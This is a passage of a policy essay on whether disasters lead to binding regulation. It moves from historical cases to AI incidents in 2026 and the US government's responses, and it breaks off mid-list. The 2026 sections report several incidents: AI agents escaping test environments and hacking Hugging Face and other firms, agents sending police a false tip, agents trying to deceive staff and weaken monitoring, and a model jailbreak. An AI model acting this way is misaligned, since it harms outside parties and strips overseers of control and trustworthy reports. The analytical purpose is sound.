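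| Grand Canyon air collision, 1956 | 128 deaths | US law creating a federal aviation agency | 2 years | Airlines and pilots | No |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Too small to measure | Stricter US rules on training and emergency plans | Months to years | US reactor operators | Partly; rules were already tightening |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Higher risk of skin cancer | Montreal Protocol | 2 years | States, and through them chemical makers | Yes, a framework convention |
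| Chernobyl, 1986 | About 30 early deaths, perhaps 9,000 from cancer | Two conventions, on notice and assistance | 5 months | States that joined | Partly; an agency could draft quickly |
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | More than $2 trillion in lost asset value | Dodd-Frank Act and Basel III capital rules | About 2 years | Banks | Partly; agencies and laws existed |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Perhaps 130 deaths from cancer | German nuclear phase-out; no new treaty | Months | German reactor operators | Yes, an earlier phase-out law |
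| WannaCry cyberattack, 2017 | About $8 billion | No international limit | None | Nobody | No |
| COVID-19, 2020 | More than 7 million recorded deaths | Pandemic Agreement of 2025 | 5 years | States that join | No |

The amount of harm a crisis causes is a poor predictor of the constraints that follow. COVID-19 killed far more people than the other eight events combined. States then took five years to adopt a treaty that has no enforcement body and does not include the United States. Chatham House found that provisions for sharing vaccines fairly and paying for preparedness are either missing from the treaty or non-binding. The Three Mile Island accident released too little radiation to have measurable health effects. American regulators still changed their rules on operator training and emergency planning, and within nine months the industry had set up its own inspection body.

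Whether there was already a bill, law or institution to build on predicts the delay somewhat better. The sulfanilamide bill was already in Congress, and after Chernobyl an experienced international agency could start drafting at once. Germany had legislated a nuclear phase-out in 2002 and had extended its reactors' lives only months before Fukushima, so politicians there mostly had to undo the extension. The pattern is loose, though, since the ozone negotiators already had a framework convention and still took about as long as Congress did after the Grand Canyon collision, when no bill was ready.

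Limits also take longer to come into effect than the delays suggest. Balleisen (2014), in *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, says the whole process often lasts a decade or more, and gives Dodd-Frank and Basel III as examples. It takes a long time to find out what caused a crisis and to work out the detailed rules.

### The elixir and the stalled bill

By the 1930s the US Food and Drugs Act of 1906 was widely considered out of date, but people disagreed bitterly about what should replace it. A new bill had been before Congress since 1933. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, reports that by 1937 the two sides had settled most of their arguments, yet Congress still had not acted.

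That June, a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers in the southern states wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug that worked very well against streptococcal infections. The company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. Massengill's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody tested whether it was poisonous, and the law did not require them to. In September the company began shipping it around the country. The mixture killed more than 100 people, many of them children with sore throats.

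The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assigned almost its entire field force of 239 inspectors and chemists to find the rest, and with help from local officials recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons. Its legal grounds were thin. The FDA could seize the product only because its label was misleading, since the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol and it didn't. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no authority to seize it.

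President Roosevelt signed the new law in June 1938. The deaths had revived the bill and led Congress to add a section requiring manufacturers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

Congress did much the same in 1962, after thalidomide, a sedative, caused thousands of severe birth defects, mostly outside the United States. Again a bill was already pending. Until then a company could sell a new drug unless the FDA objected, but the new law required the FDA to approve the drug first, according to *New Rules for New Drugs*, a history of the agency's approval process. The law also required proof that drugs work, although nobody had questioned whether thalidomide worked. Legislators seem to have passed the reform that was already pending, and only part of it addressed the disaster.

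How much the 1937 deaths changed is unclear. The bill was so close to agreement that it might have passed within a year or two anyway. But the section on new drugs seems much less likely without the deaths, and it turned out to be the most important part, because FDA reviewers later used that authority to keep thalidomide off the American market.

### Chernobyl and the ozone hole

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government kept quiet. Two days later, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected abnormal radiation. Soviet officials admitted to an accident only under Swedish pressure and didn't give a full account until late August. By the end of September, states had adopted two binding conventions. One requires a country to give early notice of a nuclear accident that could affect others, and the other sets out how countries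 help one another after an accident.

States could move that fast largely because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already existed. It employed nuclear experts and people who could draft treaties. The Soviet Union was a member, so neither side in the Cold War had to attend a conference that the other had called. By comparison, governments spent nine years negotiating the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, though that treaty was much larger.

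The two conventions are narrow, however. A state that joins may no longer hide an accident from its neighbours, but it can still build and run its reactors as it likes. This is probably why governments found the conventions easy to accept. National politics produced much stricter limits. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and the country then closed all its nuclear plants.

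Fukushima shows that having an institution ready is not always enough to produce binding constraints. The accident received the same top rating on the international scale as Chernobyl, and the IAEA had 25 more years of experience, but this time its members agreed only on a non-binding action plan.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but the industry delayed broader limits for years. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later states agreed on the Montreal Protocol, and they have since phased out about 98% of the chemicals it covers, compared with 1990 levels.

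The ozone hole gets somewhat too much credit for producing binding constraints. AI Impacts lists the Vienna Convention among the results of the hole's discovery, but governments adopted that convention, the first binding text, in March 1985, two months before the discovery appeared in print. The discovery was also only a measurement, not a disaster with identifiable victims.

By 1987, DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had also switched from opposing international limits to supporting them. It had been working on substitutes that it could sell at a profit, and a ban on CFCs would open the market to them, which is one of the things Stigler said an industry might want from the state. The Reagan administration, normally hostile to regulation, pushed for a strong treaty. It is hard to argue that the ozone hole alone caused these shifts, since the industry had resisted the same science for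 a decade.

### What the successful cases have in common

The Chatham House researchers compared the responses to the financial crisis, WannaCry and COVID-19, partly through interviews with experts. They put the strong response to the financial crisis down to four conditions:

- All the major economies suffered at once.
- Experts understood how the failure was spreading.
- Central banks, finance ministries and the G20 group of large economies already existed.
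- A few officials had enough authority to act quickly.

COVID-19 met few of these conditions. Governments argued about where the virus came from, the public distrusted experts, and the World Health Organization could not enforce anything.

The nuclear and ozone cases suggest a list of conditions fairly similar to Chatham House's: a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, an existing institution, and governments with aligned interests. In the Chernobyl case, everyone could trace the fallout to a Soviet reactor, it crossed borders, an agency was ready, and the main governments had reasons to agree. The ozone case adds an affordable solution, a condition to which Chatham House gives less weight.

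Equal harm looks like the weakest item. Chatham House expects durable rules mainly when a crisis hurts all the major powers equally, since governments otherwise shift blame or look for an advantage. Chernobyl hurt them very unequally, with little damage in the United States, and had an obvious culprit, but it still led to two conventions in five months. COVID-19 hurt every major power, but the results were poor. Rules may depend instead on whether each government expects an agreement to make it safer. Every country near a foreign reactor had a reason to want early warning, whoever was to blame for the last accident.

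Three main cases are not enough to establish which of the four conditions mattered. Better governance is also not the same as a constraint. WannaCry was malicious software that locked more than 200,000 computers within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Afterwards Britain centralised its handling of cyber emergencies, which Chatham House counts as a domestic success. The change may well have made the country safer, but it did not restrict what attackers or the companies that sell vulnerable software could do.

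Balleisen made a separate list of factors to distinguish "significant" from "cosmetic" change in domestic regulation. They included how much work the government had already done on previously blocked reforms, whether the story had clear villains and victims, whether people thought a similar crisis could happen to them, and whether similar crises kept occurring. The 2010 Deepwater Horizon explosion caused a far larger oil spill than the Exxon Valdez, yet Balleisen listed it, with a question mark, as a case of limited or cosmetic change. After the Exxon Valdez spill, Congress could draw on fourteen years of argument over oil-spill legislation, and the law it passed in 1990 phased in double hulls for tankers.

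### Counting the disasters that changed nothing

Lists of famous cases can mislead, even when they are analysed carefully. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) says that governments have historically adapted to technological change after a catastrophe, and cites the Grand Canyon collision, COVID-19 and the financial crisis. But people remember the Grand Canyon collision partly because a new agency followed it, and few people compile lists of collisions that led to nothing.

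Starting from laws and looking back for accidents can greatly exaggerate how often accidents lead to laws. Suppose an industry has 200 serious accidents and 10 major safety laws in a century, and 9 of the laws came within a year after an accident. A historian who starts from the laws will find that 90% followed a recent accident, even though at most 9 of the 200 accidents, or 4.5%, led to a law.

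Even the 90% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. If accidents occur at random and average two a year, the chance of a year without one is e⁻², or about 14%. Laws passed on randomly chosen days would therefore fall within a year after an accident about 86% of the time, almost as often as the actual laws did.

Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) acknowledge this problem in *Recalibrating risk*, the concluding chapter of *Policy Shock*, a book on oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. They say they chose cases in which some regulatory change typically followed because they wanted to know how it happened, not whether it would. They name Hurricane Katrina, Hurricane Sandy and mass shootings in the United States as crises that perhaps produced no significant change.

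A better test starts from the disasters, or from a group of countries chosen without regard to the outcome. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) compares the floods, storms, earthquakes and other natural hazards that 85 countries suffered between 2007 and 2011 with how much each country's policies for reducing disaster risk had improved by 2011–2015. It measures exposure by the number of events, deaths, people affected and economic losses, each relative to what was normal for that country in the past. It measures policy by the countries' own scores, from 1 to 5, on 22 activities.

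Countries with more frequent or more severe disasters did not improve their scores more than other countries. The correlations were very weak and, if anything, slightly negative. About three-quarters of the countries raised their scores over the period, so anyone looking for disasters followed by reform could have found dozens of examples, even with no sign that the disasters had made a difference. Japan's score did not change, despite the 2011 earthquake and tsunami and the Fukushima accident. Chile also had unusually heavy losses, but it reported the second-largest improvement of any country.

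This is good evidence against a general rule that disasters bring reform, but weaker evidence about industrial regulation. Officials graded their own countries, and they graded preparedness activities rather than limits on companies. The public also can't blame a manufacturer for an earthquake. Nuclear accidents would be a closer comparison, but *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (2016) could cite only a handful of econometric studies of how accidents affect nuclear policy.

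Guns are a product that legislators can restrict, and American states provide enough cases to count. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019), in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, found that a mass shooting leads legislators in that state to introduce 15% more gun bills over the next year. More media coverage makes the effect larger. Both findings are what Birkland would expect.

Where Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of laws passed to loosen gun restrictions doubled in the year after a mass shooting. Luca and colleagues found no significant effect on laws that tighten restrictions, and no significant effect on either kind of law under Democratic control. Laws that tighten restrictions may be too rare for the method to detect a modest effect. Still, the politicians in power seem to have used the attention the shootings drew to pass laws they already favoured. An AI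 attack could have a similar effect, since some people would respond by restricting developers and others by building stronger AI for defence.

### Limits without a disaster, and shocks that speed up a race

Governments have also agreed to limit what they do in places where no catastrophe had occurred. Under the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, states gave up military bases and nuclear explosions on the continent and agreed to let one another inspect their stations. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, they promised not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. These were anxious years, and the second treaty came five years after the Cuban missile crisis. Fear of nuclear war may therefore have helped, but evidently governments can accept limits because they fear a disaster, without first suffering one.

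Both treaties also required states to give up fairly little, since none had come to depend on missiles in Antarctica or bombs in orbit. The AI laws that passed before the incidents of 2026 fit this pattern. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 and California its law on frontier developers in 2025, and the California law in particular requires little of a careful company. These cases leave room for the narrower claim that governments need a crisis only to pass limits that require large sacrifices.

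The narrower claim is more plausible, but it has exceptions too. Balleisen and colleagues point to the US acid rain programme, which Congress created in 1990 without a preceding crisis. It required power stations to cut their sulphur dioxide emissions by roughly half, though their owners had fought such cuts for years. Congress made the programme easier to accept by letting companies trade emission permits, so that those with the cheapest options could make the largest cuts. As with ozone, lower compliance costs helped produce a binding constraint, which people often expect to require a disaster.

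Some shocks lead governments to compete rather than set limits. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. It hurt nobody, but many Americans took it as proof that their country was falling behind. Within a year the United States had created NASA and a Pentagon agency for advanced research. AI Impacts notes that people now use "Sputnik moment" for an event that makes a country change direction, especially when it realises that a competitor has a technology it lacks.

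A shock is more likely to lead to restraint if people blame the technology, and to a race if they fear a rival. An AI disaster could easily provoke both reactions at once, for example if a Chinese model caused serious damage in the United States. Fear of a disease can also speed up technology rather than constrain it. The US government responded to COVID-19 with Operation Warp Speed, which produced a vaccine in record time, a good outcome by most people's standards.

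People may even restrict something unrelated to the events that alarmed them. In the mid-1990s British scientists found that mad cow disease, a fatal brain disease in cattle, had spread to humans, and in 1997 a Scottish laboratory announced that it had cloned a sheep. Neither event involved genetically modified crops, but AI Impacts links both to a sharp rise in European opposition to them. Supermarkets then dropped the crops, and national bans grew into an unofficial moratorium across the EU.

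### Neither necessary nor sufficient

Governments have adopted binding limits without a crisis, as with the acid rain programme and the Antarctic Treaty, and crises do not always produce them. Countries did not agree on any new limit after WannaCry or a new treaty after Fukushima, and mass shootings have not made American states noticeably more likely to tighten their gun laws.

Crises can still matter a great deal. The sulfanilamide deaths almost certainly brought the 1938 law forward and made it stronger. Judging from the cases, a crisis probably makes a limit much more likely when reformers have a draft ready, the cause is clear, and the most powerful opponents either have lost influence or can tolerate the rule. Nobody has tested this on a sample that includes crises that produced no limit, so it deserves only moderate confidence.

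In the earlier worked example, waiting was better for a government than an immediate rule only if the chance that it would get a timely warning and act on it was above 80%. Support for a figure that high is hard to find in the history of other technologies.

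## What did the AI incidents of 2026 change?

Events in the United States in 2026 test that figure more directly. Anthropic told officials about a model that was alarmingly good at cyberattacks, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into other organisations' computers, and the heads of the leading developers asked for a slowdown. No reported incident killed anyone. People who study AI risk call such events warning shots because they fall short of catastrophe but make a larger danger credible. If warning shots reliably lead to limits, some limits should have followed in 2026.

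### From the Mythos alarm to the June order

In April, Anthropic briefed senior Trump administration officials on its Mythos model. Senators were alarmed too, but they did not expect to pass anything. In Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026), Republican Josh Hawley called for legislation, while fellow Republican Cynthia Lummis explained why legislating was difficult. Even senators who wanted a federal standard to override state laws disagreed on how strict it should be.

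The administration moved sooner than Congress. Lau and Frame (2026) reported in *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to give a Commerce Department testing centre early access to unreleased models, as OpenAI and Anthropic had done since 2024. The White House also drafted an order on reviewing models before release and postponed it, but Trump signed a version on 2 June, which surprised Congress. Asked the next day about AI legislation, Senator Mike Rounds told Semafor that he needed a few days "to put everything together again".

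In the order, Trump asked developers to submit their most advanced models for government review up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners". He also told security agencies to design classified tests. Lau, Frame and Lennett judged in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that the order went further than any earlier federal intervention in the AI industry, even though developers could legally decline.

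Outsiders still could not tell what the review involved. On 3 August the administration announced it had finished the framework on time but, according to Fortune (2026), did not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all seen a draft and suggested edits.

### Eighteen days of export controls

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, in Fable 5. Senior officials first asked Dario Amodei to withdraw both models voluntarily, but he refused, arguing that the weakness was too narrow to justify it. Once the controls were in place, Anthropic cut off all users because it could not identify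 foreign ones in real time.

White House officials at first told Wired that Anthropic could restore access only if it guaranteed that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of its frontier models, which security experts thought might be impossible. After two weeks of negotiation, the Commerce Department let about 100 vetted American companies, agencies and laboratories use Mythos 5 again. By 30 June Anthropic had blocked the jailbreak, and that day the department lifted the controls entirely, though it reserved the right to reconsider.

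The government had taken two leading products off the market without a new law or any known harm. Four members of the House, from both parties, demanded to know the legal basis. Legion LegalTech, a legal software company, sued because its developers in Canada had lost access.

In late June the White House asked OpenAI to release its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of vetted American organisations. OpenAI had not planned this restriction but agreed to it. The request was formally voluntary, but Anthropic had just refused a similar one and lost both products, so OpenAI had good reason to expect serious consequences if it refused.

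### The intrusion into Hugging Face

On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that someone had broken into its systems, but it did not yet know who. Five days later, OpenAI announced that one of its agents was responsible. The agent, which used two OpenAI models, one of them an unreleased prototype, had got out of a closed test environment and entered several outside systems. OpenAI had deliberately left some safeguards off for the test. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet.

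Members of Congress responded quickly by introducing bills. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on the day of OpenAI's announcement, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on testing models before deployment. Two days later, two House members introduced another that would require developers to be able to shut their models down.

Observers disagreed about how serious the intrusion was. Ajeya Cotra, who investigated it for the evaluation group METR, wrote that it felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya compared the alarm to a "Covid hoax". People also drew opposite policy lessons. Hugging Face had contained the breach with help from a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and Nvidia cited this as evidence that defenders need open tools. American legislators had similarly used the attention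 after mass shootings to advance policies they already favoured.

Birkland's focusing events are sudden and visible, like an oil slick, but an escaped agent may be visible only to its developer. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) described how the public learned from Reuters on 4 September that OpenAI agents had hacked a German website in May and turned it into a message board for one another. OpenAI officials had known for weeks. The companies that a new law would burden therefore had a good deal of control over when voters and legislators heard about the incidents that might justify it.

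### September's calls to slow down

In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that the companies were gambling with people's lives. On 12 September, Amodei published his essay asking the industry to slow down and promised outside evaluators access inside Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched that promise. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay but made no similar commitments. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that two days later Trump called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever wanted regulation that could bankrupt them.

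OpenAI then went further than anyone had required. It paused training of its most capable models on 25 September and announced three days later that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. No law stopped it from resuming whenever it chose. Competition law may discourage such restraint. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) noted that four paying subscribers had filed a proposed class action accusing the companies of illegally coordinating their slowdown.

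Senators tried twice in September 2026 to pass AI safety bills by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. On 16 September John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed requiring an emergency off switch for advanced models. Rand Paul, another Republican, objected that the rule might cover search engines and medical software, and suggested a committee to study the risks instead. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy rejected the committee as more delay. On 29 September Warner, a Democrat, tried to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026).

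The objections behind those two defeats show only that neither bill had everyone's support, which is true of most bills. The Senate did not vote on either one. Cruz was also negotiating a different bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but those talks had stalled too. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that Cruz said any committee action would have to wait until after the election.

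In Kingdon's terms, the problem also arrived when most of the people who could have acted on it were away from Washington. Irwin pointed out that the Senate was in recess until 14 September and the House had one week of sessions left before November. Members also had a budget, a war with Iran and their own campaigns to deal with. Twenty representatives had signed a letter asking for open hearings on the Hugging Face intrusion, but nothing came of it.

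### The White House accord

A few hours' work at the White House produced what two months in Congress had not, at least on paper. On 29 September, the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine lists the four layers of control that the companies agreed to set up:

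- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and that keep it from entering other people's systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them

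These are sensible controls and would probably make the companies safer. But the reports go to each company's own board, and the accord carries no penalty, though Trump called it "morally binding". The text leaves open the possibility of making the measures law later, and the signatories disagreed about how much remained to be done. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as companies taking responsibility for safety thanks to Trump.

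### A task force and an election

On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. It has 120 days to report, until around the start of February 2027. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its charter allows it to consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards. Scott Kupor, a vice chair, wants officials to be able to check companies' safety claims for themselves. In an interview covered in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he also warned that slowing down would not stop America's rivals.

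The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can already compel answers. In mid-October it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on their recent incidents and safeguards, and it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. On 16 October, three other federal bodies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of agents. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also recorded new disclosures. Anthropic's agents sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. While working on internal coding tasks, OpenAI's agents tried to deceive staff and weaken the company's monitoring.

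In the November elections, Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. More than half of voters in NBC's exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new members take office in January.

### How quickly, and how binding

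The table sorts the main responses by the four levels of limit, from a pledge (the weakest) to the power to forbid (the strongest). For responses from September to mid-October, the delay starts on 16 July, when Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

| Response | Date | Delay | Strength | Who gained discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order on pre-release review | 2 June | 5–9 weeks after the Mythos briefing | Pledge | Security agencies, which design the tests |
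| Export controls on Anthropic's models | 12 June | Unclear; probably short | Power to forbid | Commerce Department |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | Late June | No public incident | Pledge, under pressure | White House |
| California laws on evaluators and auditors | 9 September | 8 weeks | Groundwork for later duties | State officials |
| White House accord | 29 September | 11 weeks | Pledge | Companies |
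| Super Intelligence Force | 4 October | 11 weeks | None yet; report due in 120 days | Nobody yet |
| FTC subpoenas | Mid-October | 13 weeks | Disclosure duty, for two companies | FTC |
| Ten incident practices | 16 October | 13 weeks | Weaker than a pledge | Nobody |
| Federal law on frontier models | None | None after 20 weeks | None | Nobody |

Pledges and executive action came within weeks, but CNA reported in October that Congress had yet to pass a federal AI law. By early December, Congress had still not passed one for frontier models.

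In response to the incidents, federal officials made requests of companies and once forbade something outright. They created no enforceable duty for all frontier developers, because a president would normally need Congress to impose one with penalties. Without Congress, a president can make requests at any time and can sometimes stretch an old power, such as export control, to cover a new product.

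The severity of the government's response also had little to do with how much harm had occurred. In June it forced two Anthropic models offline over a weakness that had caused no reported harm. In July an OpenAI agent broke into several organisations, and the government imposed nothing comparable. Part of the reason may be legal, since export controls are better suited to concerns about foreign users than to an accident during a test. But the administration had also been fighting Anthropic since February. In its October filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny.

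This way of acting gave officials more discretion than a statute would have. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the administration was choosing company by company who could use new models, with "No law. No process. No oversight." Dean Ball, who wrote much of Trump's AI plan before OpenAI hired him, said the government's requirements for approval changed constantly and were secret "even to the administration itself". A well-written statute would limit both the discretion companies keep under pledges and the discretion officials gain from improvised orders, so neither group has much reason to push for one quickly. Anthropic is a partial exception, probably because it had just been subject to such an order.

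Timing alone does not show that the incidents caused these responses. The public learned of new incidents at least eight times between mid-July and late October, so almost anything Washington did in those months would have come soon after one. A few links have better support. Officials who knew about the review order told reporters that it reflected growing anxiety about national security, which the Mythos briefing had heightened. The accord's wording on models that enter other systems closely matches the companies' earlier disclosures. There is less reason to credit the July intrusion with new legislation, because Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte had already published a 269-page draft of a frontier AI law in June.

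### Were the incidents too small?

Congress might have returned from recess to act if the incidents of 2026 had killed people or been much larger disasters. They caused embarrassment, repair costs and some stolen access. Mowshowitz noted that the Hugging Face intrusion would not even reach the threshold in Anthropic's draft bill.

But in the historical cases, including Three Mile Island, the size of the harm was a poor guide to what followed. A ready draft, a clear cause and weakened or tolerant opponents seemed to matter more, and in 2026 only the cause was clear. Drafts existed, but their supporters had not settled the main dispute. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that many Democrats considered Trahan and Obernolte's FRONTIER Act unacceptable because it would override state laws. The 1938 drug bill had been much closer to agreement. The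 most powerful opponent of new rules, the president, had lost none of his influence over Republicans in Congress by September.

California had fewer such obstacles. Eight weeks after the Hugging Face disclosure, Governor Newsom signed laws that create a system for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering auditors. California and the federal government faced the same incidents. This is only one comparison, and the California laws are modest, but it suggests that politics explains more of the difference in their responses than the amount of harm does.

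### Did the accord do the job?

Supporters of the accord can argue that no statute was necessary. Within eleven weeks, six companies promised outside audits and board oversight, while a law might have taken years and locked in today's ideas about safety. If the companies keep their promises, waiting for legislation would have been the worse choice.

Nobody outside the companies can yet tell whether they are keeping the accord's commitments. The incidents that came to light in October don't settle this, because agents may have caused them before anyone signed. AI Central also points out that the signatories already had internal controls of this kind, so it is hard to credit the accord with any improvement. Better evidence would be each company naming its auditor, publishing at least a summary of the findings, and delaying a profitable release because of them. OpenAI did hold back GPT-6.1 Astra,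 but it announced that the day before the accord.

### Is the window still open?

Twenty weeks is a short time for a legislature to pass a law. The 1938 drug law took longer, even though a bill was already pending. So the lack of a federal AI law by December is weak evidence that there will never be one.

There are reasons to expect another serious attempt. Senate Democrats say they will make AI a top priority in January, and Cruz told WFTV that he hopes the parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk (*Senator proposes select committee on AI*). Nat Purser, who works for a group that supports mandatory audits, told AP that she is more optimistic than she was a year ago because the public is paying attention and the states are passing laws. But the same AP article, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), found no consensus in Congress on which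 ideas should go into a final bill. Lawmakers still disagree about pre-emption and even about whether the Senate needs a new AI committee.

With 56 seats, Senate Democrats need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Overriding a Trump veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member votes. If no Democrat defects, that requires 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. Some Republicans, including Kennedy and Hawley, already want limits, but getting 11 senators to vote against a president of their own party would be hard. A binding federal law before Trump leaves office in January 2029 therefore probably depends on his signature, or on an event alarming enough to make many Republicans vote against him.

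## Can the developers of frontier models be constrained?

Frontier developers face some constraints even without a federal law. They have made promises about how they will build their models, and California, New York, Illinois and the EU have turned some of those promises into legal duties. How much these promises and duties achieve depends heavily on which stage of a model's life they cover.

### From training to copied weights

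Training a model begins with pretraining, a long phase in which it learns from enormous amounts of data. A regulator can require a company to assess the risks before pretraining starts, to guard the model against theft, or to wait. Waiting leaves expensive chips idle or doing less valuable work, and a rival may use the time to catch up.

The company's own staff and software agents then start using the model, sometimes long before any customer can. Outsiders see very little of this stage, but most of OpenAI's rogue agents came from it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. A rule for internal use could require tests, activity logs or human approval of certain actions. The main drawback would be slower research. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, as Reuters reported in The Straits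 Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

Release is the easiest stage to police, because nobody can sell a model to millions of people in secret. A regulator can demand tests, a waiting period or a licence before release, and the company loses sales while it waits. In February 2025 Anthropic's safety staff worried that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help someone make a biological weapon. After testing it for almost a week, they concluded that it was less capable than they had feared, and the company released it. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), Amodei found even that short delay painful, because competitors were about to release their models.

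Once customers have the model, the developer can watch for misuse, report incidents, turn away risky users and shut the model down. Much of the burden falls on customers, who lose some privacy and also lose the product if an official orders a shutdown, as Anthropic's customers did in June.

The last stage is the copying of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. While the weights are still inside the company, a law can require strong security or forbid the developer to publish them. Once they are outside, none of the earlier controls work, because anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards and run the model privately.

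### How companies rewrite their own rules

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, an early example of the frameworks in which developers say what dangerous abilities they will test for and how they will respond. It sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). An ASL-2 model may give instructions for a biological weapon, but not reliably or in more detail than a web search. An ASL-3 model could substantially help someone with basic technical training. Other developers soon published their own frameworks, most of which have since changed.

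| Promise | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, on preparing for the next level of danger | 2023: will "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3" | 2025: outlines ASL-4 abilities, without the detailed warning-sign tests promised in 2023 |
| Anthropic, on pausing | 2023: will pause training if its safety measures fall behind | 2026: will delay as needed, but only while it has a lead over competitors |
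| OpenAI, on dangerous models | 2023: will not release a model that still poses high risk after safeguards | 2025: may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones |

The first change came to light when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported Anthropic's response that the 2023 text was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels work. Anthropic had disclosed the change, but in a marked-up PDF that few people would have opened.

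The other two changes matter more because they make a company's restraint depend on its rivals. This is understandable, since a company that pauses alone gets nothing in the race between two developers described earlier. A conditional promise is therefore easier to believe than an unconditional one, but it is also easier to escape because some competitor will nearly always be less careful.

### Amodei's two essays

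In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for the slowdown he asked for in September. One was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI with little human involvement, which he thinks has drastically sped up progress since the summer. The other was the Hugging Face intrusion. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could hijack computers across the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

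Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little from the models of that time about how a dangerous one would behave. They can learn much more from current models, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. Whether to support a slowdown depends heavily on whether he is right, because a delay would achieve little if safety research needs much more capable models to study, or if companies spend the extra time on products.

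His plan had three steps:

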